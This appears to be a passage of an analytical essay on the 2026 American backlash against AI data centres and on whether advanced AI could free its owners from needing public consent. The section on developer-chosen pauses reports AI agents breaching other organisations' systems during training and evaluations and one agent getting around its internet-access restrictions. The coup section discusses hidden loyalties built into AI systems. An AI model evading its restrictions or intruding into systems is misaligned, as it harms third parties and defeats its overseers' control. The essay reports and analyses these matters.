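A 25-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 6,300 homes, based on a conversion that Texas reporters use. The 25-megawatt limit keeps out the very large sites that AI companies want but allows smaller ones. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ban and is collecting signatures to put a constitutional amendment with the same limit on the 2027 ballot, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

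Measures elsewhere varied just as much. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. One in Maine lasts 180 days. In Alhambra, California, 82% of voters approved a ban.

The form of a measure affects how long it will last. A council can usually repeal an ordinance by itself, but changing a city's charter normally takes another public vote. Residents who put a ban in the charter therefore don't have to trust the next council to keep it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, people wanted the right to vote for a similar reason, because they couldn't trust those in power to keep their promises.

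The 40 victories in 41 votes don't show how other American towns would vote. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people are more likely to organise one where a developer has already angered them. In Ohio, the 11 bans won an average of 73% of the vote, but only 55% of adults across the state opposed a data centre in their community in an October poll by Ohio Northern University.

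### Did data centres decide the big races?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising a moratorium on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. A Republican campaign memo had warned that data centres were the biggest drag on Husted's chances.

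According to Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, *Newsweek* found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But President Trump was the best-known supporter of data centres, and candidates close to him had other problems. The war with Iran had pushed petrol to $4.14 a gallon, the highest price ever recorded on an American election day. A supporter of data centres who lost because of the war, petrol prices or Trump himself would still count towards *Newsweek*'s finding.

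Data centres could have decided the Ohio race. Brown won by 4.9 percentage points, so about one voter in 40 switching to him from Husted would account for the whole margin. Far more voters nationally, 23%, called data centres crucial, but some who did so may have supported Brown anyway, and an exit poll doesn't measure how many Brown voters would otherwise have chosen Husted. In the CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

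The August survey offers slightly better evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But the researchers questioned each person only once, so they can't rule out that some people turned against Trump first and then against the data centres he was promoting.

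However, Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. The magazine's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue.

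Reason's explanation fits what happened in several states. In Texas, Abbott suspended permits before the election, and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed his position. In Wisconsin, a Republican pushed his opponent, David Crowley, into supporting a moratorium that Crowley had previously rejected. If both candidates give way, voters have no reason to choose between them on that issue, so the election result will show no effect even though the public got much of what it wanted. Among the 34 winners of governor's races that AP had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

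Some of the stronger claims come from people with a stake in them. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in contested areas. But the head of the technology policy group Chamber of Progress told Nazzaro and Frazin that the "data center election" was wishful thinking. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, thought Abbott lost by too much for an earlier change of position to have saved him.

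A better test would compare precincts near a proposed data centre with similar precincts farther away, before and after the developer announced the project. Aidt and Franck did something like this with the Swing riots.

### What opponents have stopped

More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved moratoria or bans before the November elections, according to Truthout. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoria, as Rogelberg reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). Counting them exaggerates their effect, because a moratorium blocks nothing in a township where no developer wanted to build, and many expire.

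Some of the November votes affected specific projects. Wilmington's voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres beside a proposed data-centre campus. In Ashville, 82% voted against the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two buildings. Upper Sandusky's ban threatens a project worth nearly $1 billion. Smartland Energy planned to build a 150-megawatt gas power station there and sell the electricity to a data centre next door. The company said it respected the vote and would take time to evaluate it.

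Projects that already have approval are much harder to stop. In many states, a developer who has permits or has started building has a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead. Voters in Piqua recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. As in Festus, removing the officials didn't by itself cancel the approval.

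Limits on new building can benefit companies that built early. According to the National Law Review, investors have begun to value data centres more highly if they are running or fully approved, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A ban could therefore help an AI company that already has its sites by keeping out a smaller rival, which people who want to stop AI from concentrating power might not welcome.

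Estimates of the total value of blocked projects are rough. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It put the total for the following three months at $98 billion. These figures predate the largest wave of opposition and combine blocked projects with delayed ones. They also use the full value each developer announced, which it would have spent over several years, if at all. Clayco's abandoned site in St Charles would count as blocked, although the company moved on to Festus.

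Even these sums are small compared with the $700 billion that five companies plan to spend in one year. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimated all past and planned investment in the state's data centres up to 2030 at $40 billion, which the five companies would spend nationally in about three weeks. But they also need sites with enough electricity, which are scarce, and losing a good one can delay a project more than the site's price suggests.

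The Nasdaq stock index fell to 11% below its record high on the Thursday after the election, but KSL attributes this to investors' fears that rising borrowing costs would slow construction. Anyone measuring the effect of the backlash in 2027 will have to separate it from the effect of higher borrowing costs.

### Eight weeks without permits in Texas

Among large states, Texas came closest to a statewide halt on data centres. It has about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, so a long halt there would affect far more capacity than a ban in a small Ohio town.

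In 2025, Governor Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, he ordered regulators to audit data centres before letting them connect to the electric grid, and described this as a pause on all new data centres. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) describes large gaps in the order. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, could hold up only projects requesting at least 75 megawatts, and data centres that planned to generate all their own power were exempt. Parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso use other grids, and it was unclear how regulators would stop new connections there.

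On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (National Law Review, *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers*, 2026). This closed part of the gap, because a data centre may need such a permit to run its own power station or take water from a river. But in the following weeks two watchdog groups identified 35 permitting actions by the state's regulators (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The environmental agency replied that it was complying with the order (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). The state later shut down an automatic system that had kept issuing permits.

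Abbott lost the election on 3 November. By 18 November, the agency was reviewing permits for data centres again, according to AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott had promised to wait for the audit, but the pause on environmental permits ended after about eight weeks, three weeks before ERCOT expected to publish its findings.

The commitment problem would predict this timing. A governor under pressure made a concession that he could withdraw by himself, and it ended soon after the election. The reviews may have resumed for an administrative reason, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause was only for show. Hinojosa had called it a pause "in name only" during the campaign. She will take office in January after promising a moratorium and saying she would block permits if a project was a bad deal for Texans or residents had no say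 in it.

### Why tougher laws may come from the states

The new Congress can investigate AI companies and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, including 67 senators. Democrats won 54 seats in the Senate, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026). Senators from farming states with angry ranchers might join them on a narrow bill about water or electricity prices, but the 13 extra votes would be hard to get.

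State governments face no such obstacle. Democrats gained full control in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton has proposed a moratorium with exceptions for projects that meet certain conditions. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also signed a law in May to protect residents from the costs of very large data centres.

Winning candidates may weaken their campaign promises once they have to balance a budget. Crowley, who promised a moratorium in Wisconsin, told AP after the election that he was considering disclosure rules, proof of local support and protection from higher bills, all of which developers could accept. Analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal also expected tighter regulation more than broad bans, and thought some projects would move to other states.

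### How the industry has responded

Technology companies and their owners have spent heavily on politics, with poor results in November. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave at least $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who support AI. According to Truthout, about $224 million of that went to Texas, where his side lost the governorship and an open Senate seat. Musk has many political interests, so some of this money may have had nothing to do with data centres. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures. Even if the true ratio was far lower, the spending didn't win over the three quarters of voters who disliked the proposals.

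Companies have also made promises. Soon after the election, the advocacy group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which its members promised to pay for their own power, reduce water use, create local jobs and be open about their plans (WVXU, *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). OpenAI, which now calls its data centres "compute campuses", published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Google said it would stop requiring officials to sign confidentiality agreements, a practice that had angered residents who learned of projects late.

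Residents have reason to wonder whether developers will keep voluntary pledges after construction begins. In the village of Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters approved an ordinance that requires a developer seeking tax breaks to first post a bond to back its promises about jobs and tax revenue. Those promises are much easier to believe because the developer stands to lose money if it breaks them. The ordinance got a larger share of the vote than any of Ohio's bans, though one village's vote is little evidence of what people elsewhere would accept.

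Trump has suggested that AI companies pay a "dividend" to communities that accept a data centre. He claimed that financial deals had made unpopular projects extremely popular, but gave no examples. The idea might persuade people who worry about their bills. In earlier CBS News polling, more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad. But many communities would also have to decide that the money outweighed the noise and lost farmland, and an organiser in Conneaut, Ohio, told WVXU that his group wanted no development on viable farmland at all.

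Developers often find it easier to move a project than to persuade residents to accept it. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, hopes towns will eventually repeal their bans, but warned that strict state rules could send developers elsewhere. Each move takes time and may lead to a worse site, though it need not greatly reduce how much is built nationally. Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to leave some parts of the country open to data centres and others closed. Moving abroad would be less attractive if Trump carried out his threat to penalise American companies that build there. After the election Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

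### Strikes and contracts

Workers have won some limits on AI through strikes. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract prevented studios from forcing them to use AI and required studios to tell them if material they received was AI-generated. Actors struck for 118 days the same year and won the right to refuse or be paid for digital copies of themselves. In 2024, dockworkers on the American east coast went on strike for three days, and the contract that followed kept a ban on fully automated port equipment.

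Like the American musicians of 1942, these unions had power because their employers still needed them. But they signed agreements with studios and port operators, not with the companies that develop AI. A studio's promise to its writers slows OpenAI down only by slightly reducing what it can sell. The agreements also last only a few years. The Samsung workers had more power over the AI industry itself, but they used it to win money rather than to slow AI down.

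### Opposition outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about its growing use in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, the highest shares in the survey. Only 16% of South Koreans were, so the American backlash is a poor guide to what will happen in South Korea.

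Opponents of a data centre in the small Dutch town of Zeewolde succeeded where those in Festus have not. The town council approved a huge Meta data centre in December 2021, but three months later a local party that opposed it came first in the council election. The Dutch senate also asked the national government, which owned part of the land, to hold the project up. Meta suspended its plans that month and abandoned them in July 2022. Zeewolde's election came before Meta had everything it needed to build, and the national government could also refuse. In Festus, the council had signed its agreement before residents could vote.

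### Threats and violence

A few people have gone beyond protest, as in the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a reported threat from a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had cut ties with him and was committed to nonviolence.

Any effect of such incidents on public opinion is hard to detect. Opposition to local data centres was about seven in ten in May and about three quarters in November, so violence does not seem to have discredited the peaceful campaigns, which won through petitions, lawsuits and votes. Violence could still affect policy in ways that polls miss, by discouraging people from serving on councils or persuading officials to hold fewer public meetings.

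### Pauses that the developers chose

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work in 2026, but in response to security incidents involving their own AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It halted more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Anthropic suspended some training and outside cyber-security tests for several weeks after its models breached the systems of three organisations during evaluations.

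The companies imposed these pauses on themselves and could decide when to end them. Fear of new laws may have encouraged them to act, but the immediate cause was that their systems had behaved dangerously. Such pauses depend more on how often the systems misbehave than on public anger, so counting them as victories for the protesters would lead a forecaster to overestimate the effect of that anger. The pauses interrupted the training and testing of the most advanced models for weeks, while a town's ban does not affect those models but makes it harder to find somewhere to run the next ones.

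## Could advanced AI free its owners from the need for public consent?

The people who voted against data centres or threatened to strike at Samsung had some power over the AI industry because it still needed land, electricity and skilled workers. Several writers expect AI to end this dependence, and not only for AI companies. They argue that past elites gave way to public demands because those elites needed workers to run their factories, taxpayers to fund their governments and soldiers to defend them. If machines did the work, kept order and produced the income that governments tax, angry people would have little left to withhold.

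### Four versions of the argument

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Strikes and riots worried European elites partly because they stopped production, and employers also wanted healthy, literate workers for their own reasons. Carvalho argues that AGI and capable robots would remove both the worry about lost production and the need for such workers. An owner of robots might not need anyone, whereas even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. Carvalho therefore doubts that elites would support a universal basic income for displaced workers, since the elites would get nothing in return. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

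Carvalho also explains how tax revenue could disappear. A family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes nearly every step. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell much less, so there would be little to tax. In his view, AI could weaken democracy this way even if it were cheap and no company dominated the market.

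*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses more on what governments and companies choose to invest in. States that get their income from oil or minerals often neglect their citizens, and Drago and Laine expect the same of any state or company that gets its income from AI. They also describe how office workers might lose their jobs once an AI system can do a junior employee's work for a hypothetical $10,000 a year. The company first cuts back on hiring, then dismisses its junior staff, and only later replaces its managers. This order matters for protest because the first people harmed have never worked for the company and so can't go on strike against it.

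Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how the public could lose influence without anyone planning it. Companies replace employees with AI, and governments replace officials and soldiers, because those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Citizens may still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. People might stay prosperous despite losing influence or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. AI might free its owners from the need for public consent only for a while, since they could also lose control as they come to depend on systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

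Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coup plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later uses. A small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Such a coup could succeed while most people still had jobs, because the plotters would have to replace only the people who could stop them.

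### Does influence depend on being useful?

Apart from the coup scenario, these accounts assume that people have influence largely because elites need what they produce. History only partly supports this. American cotton planters depended on slaves, who had no rights. Migrants do most of the work in several Gulf states but can't vote, and the authorities can deport those who cause trouble. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho himself thinks American politicians can't dismantle Social Security, the public pension scheme, although he considers it unaffordable.

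Pensioners are powerful mainly because so many of them vote. This suggests that political rights can protect people who are no longer economically useful, as long as somebody enforces those rights. Automation is therefore most dangerous if it also makes elections easier to ignore or abolish.

Rich countries have already stopped needing one form of mass cooperation, large-scale military service. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that railways made huge armies possible and that guided weapons later made them less attractive. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Nobody lost the vote as a result, but the top rate of income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. The tax cuts had many other causes, and the government still needed people as workers and taxpayers. Still, the case hints that people who lose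 leverage may suffer financially long before their rights are taken away.

### Automation in the franchise model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolution if the share of capital that survives it, μ, is larger than the share they already own. In the earlier example, where 80% of people were poor, these shares were 50% and 40%, so the poor would gain.

AI could lower μ. Rebels who seize a farm can grow food on it, but if they seize a data centre, its owners might be able to disable the software remotely, and the rebels would eventually need to import replacement chips. If μ falls to 0.3, a revolution would leave the poor worse off. But capital in the model includes skills, which lose their value when a machine can do the same job. If displacement cuts the poor's share of all capital to 24% and the rich gain what the poor lose, a revolution would again leave the poor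 better off.

| | Original example | Less capital survives | Workers also lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capital that survives (μ) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Share that the poor own | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Capital per poor person now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Capital per poor person after a revolution | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Does revolution pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

Automation can therefore make a revolution less rewarding while giving people more reason to attempt one. It could also raise μ, because rebels who obtained a copy of an AI model might be able to run it without its former owners.

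The poor would gain by revolting both in the original example (first column) and after automation (last column), but the elite is in a much stronger position in the second case. If a revolt is possible in 30% of periods, even the highest possible tax could not prevent one in the original example. After automation, a tax of about 29% whenever a revolt is possible would be enough, because the poor would gain so little from a revolution.

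The elite would then have little reason to extend the vote and might want to take it away from people who already have it. A rich person's position would be worth about 35 under elite rule with occasional transfers to the poor, compared with about 27 in a democracy. The poor would receive these transfers only when they were dangerous.

The rich make even these transfers only if repression would cost them more. The transfers cost a rich person about 21% of income in each period when a revolt is possible, so an elite that could prevent revolts for less would pay the poor nothing.

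Tax avoidance could make the elite's position worse. In the example, taxes can't usefully exceed 40%, because untaxed capital earns only 60% as much as taxed capital. If robots like those in Carvalho's car factory raised that figure to 80%, the limit would fall to 20%. Occasional transfers would then be too small to prevent a revolt, and the elite would again have to share power or use force.

The model also assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds, which is implausible if the police are automated. Its results are most relevant to a period when AI has already displaced many workers but the elite still relies on people to keep order.

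### Are oil states a good comparison?

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, compare a future AI-funded state with today's oil states. Political scientists call a government that lives on income like oil revenue a rentier state. According to Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, the term got its current meaning in 1970, when Hossein Mahdavy used it for states that receive large payments from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help produce it.

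Income from AI only partly fits this definition. Few people might be needed to produce it, but many of the customers live in the same country as the developers, and the money goes to companies. A government has to tax those companies to get the money, so it could come to depend on them instead of on its citizens. Carvalho expects the government to make a deal that gives the companies a say in its spending.

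Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, summarises the usual argument about resource wealth. A government with oil money doesn't need to tax people much, so they have less reason to demand that it account for its spending. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) supports this argument. Among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Their governments could keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. Fewer people moved into the industrial and office jobs where workers often organise.

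Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways, so an oil-rich dictatorship might have been a dictatorship even without oil. They therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. They found no such effect, and in some of their results countries became more democratic as that income grew.

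Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to obstruct democracy only around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and rulers got the money themselves. If this is right, a long historical average will hide the recent effect, and the comparison with AI depends heavily on ownership. In 2026, private companies own the most valuable AI systems, so the industry looks more like the oil industry before nationalisation. A government would resemble a modern oil state only if it took over much of the profit from AI, or if the largest companies and the state merged, as Carvalho fears.

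Oil-rich rulers still worry about unrest. As revolts spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending, including houses, public sector jobs and higher pay, but offered no national elections. His response resembles the elite's best strategy in the automated version of the model, but it also shows that people can make a ruler spend money on them even when he doesn't need their taxes.

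Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found its large oil fields in 1969, is often cited as proof that good institutions can prevent the resource curse. A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* rightly objected to using a comparison of Norway with the Congo as evidence, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. But Haber and Menaldo's study gives little reason to think a new source of income can by itself destroy an established democracy. Countries that are already democratic when AI replaces their workers may have a better chance of avoiding a similar curse than the oil monarchies did.

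### Surveillance and protest in China

Carvalho cites *AI-tocracy* (2023) as evidence that AI is already helping governments suppress dissent. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of unrest in China with local government purchasing records. Police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

Officials bought the technology where they expected unrest, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the technology reduced later protest. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less in areas that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts also later developed more software. In a separate paper, the same researchers found that China exports surveillance AI to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

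The study shows that facial recognition discourages people who might protest if the weather is good, but it shows less about people angry enough to protest in the rain. It also measures unrest using news reports, so it could miss protests where officials are better at keeping them out of the news.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that Chinese counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after they introduced digital surveillance systems. This supports the fear that rulers who can easily identify their opponents will stop spending money to keep everyone else content.

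But surveillance did not prevent the Chinese protests of November 2022, even though China's government had invested more in it than any other. After a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, crowds in several cities demonstrated against the government's strict COVID-19 rules, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police used phone data to trace participants, but within about two weeks the government dropped most of the rules. The protests may only have hastened the decision, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the rules were damaging the economy.

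Iran is a more recent example. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a mobile app to catch women who broke headscarf rules. Yet many women had stopped wearing headscarves, and in December 2024 the government had postponed a law that would have increased the penalties. Software could identify the women, but officials still had to decide whether to punish huge numbers of people and risk another uprising like the one in 2022.

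In both cases, people still had to act on what the machines detected. Surveillance makes each arrest easier, but a government still needs police, courts and prisons to punish a large part of the population. It would be free of that constraint only if it could automate enforcement too.

### Permits, chips and electricity

The owners of AI still need other people to build and supply their data centres, which require electricians, power stations, specialised chips and permits from local officials. Carvalho notes that in early 2025 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print them. Even a government that had nothing to fear from its own citizens would still depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

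This gives people more power over the growth of AI than over its use. Once a data centre is running, it needs only a small staff, and local voters can no longer stop it by refusing a permit. Carvalho also expects governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land and energy because they want economic growth and fear falling behind China. The public would lose most of its remaining power over construction once robots could build and maintain power stations, chip factories and other robots, a much harder task than automating office work.

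Taxes matter sooner, because the US federal government still depends on the public's income. In the 2024 fiscal year, it got about 84% of its revenue from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and only about 11% from tax on company profits. If AI replaced many workers before Congress changed the tax system, the government would need more money to support the unemployed just as its main source of revenue was shrinking.

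### Soldiers and police

Armies can't yet do without soldiers. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. But people operated the machines remotely, and others had to repair, load and transport them. A government trying to control a city would also need to search buildings, guard prisoners and tell protesters from passers-by.

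AI could make a ruler safer from mutiny even if it replaced only some of his security forces. Suppose he needs 100,000 police to control the capital, and AI lets each officer do the work of ten. He would then need only 10,000 and could choose those with the closest ties to his family or party. Rulers such as Bahrain's already choose their forces for loyalty, and needing fewer people would let them be far more selective.

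A smaller force has its own weakness, because each member is harder to replace. A few hundred maintenance technicians might be able to ground a drone fleet, but a few hundred infantrymen could hardly stop an army. The ruler escapes this problem only if the machines can maintain themselves or he can quickly replace the technicians.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might, and that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. This could protect the public even after full automation, but only if the ruler couldn't retrain the systems or replace them with more obedient ones.

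### Would the owners compete?

AI companies and politicians could compete for public support, as Disraeli may have done when he extended the vote in 1867. If Carvalho is wrong about concentration and capable AI becomes cheap, no company could threaten to cut off a whole country, and smaller states could run their own systems. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

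Competition helps the public only if people still have something to offer. A politician will court unemployed voters if elections decide who governs, and a company will court customers who have money to spend. If people had neither votes nor money, rival owners would gain little by helping them. Kulveit and colleagues even expect competition to speed up the loss of human influence, because any company or country that kept people in important jobs would fall behind.

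It is also unclear whether several owners would remain evenly matched for long. The reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted that a handful of people could each control an AGI at about the same level. If one owner pulled far ahead, the others could no longer restrain him. Competition among the owners therefore protects the public best while their systems are roughly equal and elections still matter.

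### AI agents for the opposition

The same technology could help the elite's opponents organise. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A small campaign group could use them to draft policy proposals and run campaigns, work that would otherwise require paid staff. But a company could use thousands of agents to flood a public consultation or produce personalised propaganda. The outcome depends on who has access to agents, how good the agents are and how many each side can afford. Adding near-identical agents brings diminishing returns, so a group with a few good agents would not always lose to one with thousands.

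The opposition would also be renting its AI agents from the people it opposed. Sharp and colleagues point out that cloud providers and software platforms decide who can connect to their systems and on what terms. A model that anyone can download is harder to take away, but running many copies still takes a lot of computing power.

Pakistan offers a small example from before such agents existed. Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison during the 2024 election campaign, and his party used AI to imitate his voice in speeches. Candidates the party supported won more seats than any other group, though nobody can tell how much the speeches contributed. His opponents then formed a coalition government, and Khan stayed in prison.

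AI is likely to help opposition movements most while people can still strike, vote or fill the streets, and the main difficulty is organising them. Once people have lost those forms of power, better organisation would give them little leverage.

### Bargaining over data

People might also gain bargaining power from the data AI developers get from them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form groups to negotiate over their data. A developer can easily do without one writer's work, but a group that represented most of a profession could demand payment, limits on how companies use its members' work, or reports on that use.

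For the proposal to work, competition law would have to allow producers to bargain together, which could otherwise count as price-fixing. The groups would have to stop developers from getting the same material elsewhere without permission. Researchers would also need better ways to measure how much particular data improves a model, so that both sides could agree on a price.

Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation, because they think AI companies have too much political influence and laws are hard to coordinate across countries. They also doubt that freely available models would be enough, since the best models may stay private and people need capital to profit from the others. But their plan needs help from regulators, whom the same companies will lobby.

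Because AI developers have already copied much of the public internet, they could also hold out against such groups for a while, as record companies did against the musicians' union in 1942. New information is still valuable to them, particularly news, scientific results and records of how experts work. But they also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which takes much less human writing. Bargaining over data will work only while AI needs new information that people can withhold. A system that could run its own experiments and learn from the results would need much less of that information.

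### Would people wait until they had lost their power?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which a loss of human influence could reinforce itself, but almost none in which people fight back. He thinks anticipation of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that displaced professionals may organise better than earlier victims of automation did. He also expects the results to differ between countries, since the European Union, for example, has stronger job protection and social security than the United States.

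Jedlička's historical evidence is rather thin. He relies on the Luddites and the Swing rioters, while accepting that their direct impact was often short-lived, and he doesn't explain how a movement would defeat automated police. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect AI to make it much less effective. Jedlička is most convincing about the period before that, when people can see what is coming and still act on it.

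It is doubtful that they would act in time. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Carvalho, 62% of people expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected such an impact on themselves. Job losses in the order Drago and Laine describe could also divide workers, since senior employees might benefit from AI for years after companies stopped hiring graduates.

Jedlička expects some people to side with the industry in any case. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and others whose income depends on AI, opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it. The owners would still need consent, but only from the loyalists. They could treat this smaller group well and ignore everyone else, as some oil monarchies look after their citizens but not their migrant workers.

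People who do see the danger still face a severe commitment problem. An AI company or government can promise to share its wealth after automation, but by then the public may have no way to enforce the promise. The public is in a better position to demand a lasting concession while the owners still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Owning a share of AI would be better than a promise of future income, for the same reason that land reform in South Korea and Taiwan was better than a promise of annual payments. But shares are less secure than land, which a farmer can live on and defend, because shareholders depend on managers to pay dividends and on courts to enforce payment.

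## Should forecasts and plans for AI assume political stability?

If people lose their leverage as AI improves, a backlash has to come early to have much effect. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a backlash would probably come early and could delay AGI for a long time. He was writing for a contest on how likely AGI was by 2043, and he thought most forecasters had overlooked how the public might react. When AGI arrives depends on how hard the technical problems are and on how much talent, money and equipment go into solving them. Forecasters argued about the difficulty but assumed that the resources would keep growing.

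Miller expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to give people vivid reasons to hate the industry. Unemployed lawyers and programmers would have the education, savings and free time to organise. Dislike would then become moral stigma, which spreads to anyone who deals with the stigmatised person. AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would move to other software jobs. Investors would avoid AI companies, as many already avoid tobacco companies, and so would landlords, law firms and suppliers of computing power. Stigma would also make laws against AGI easier to pass and enforce. Miller's precedents were human cloning and chemical weapons. Governments banned chemical weapons after the public learned what mustard gas had done in the First World War.

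Neither of those had many satisfied customers, though. Miller also mentions cannabis, which many American states legalised as the stigma faded. Stigma against AI could fade too, since people who condemn it in a poll may also use it at work.

Most readers who replied to Miller agreed with him. But one feared that workers would realise what AGI meant for their jobs only shortly before it could replace them, when strikes and votes would no longer have much effect. Miller wanted enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone attacked researchers. The same reader doubted that a movement could control its anger so precisely.

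Three years later, the funding has continued. The Week's *The data center backlash* gives an estimate that six big technology companies will spend $1 trillion on data centres in 2027. The closest parallel to Miller's supplier boycott is some towns refusing to provide land. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, but few opponents in the August survey gave distrust of AI as their reason.

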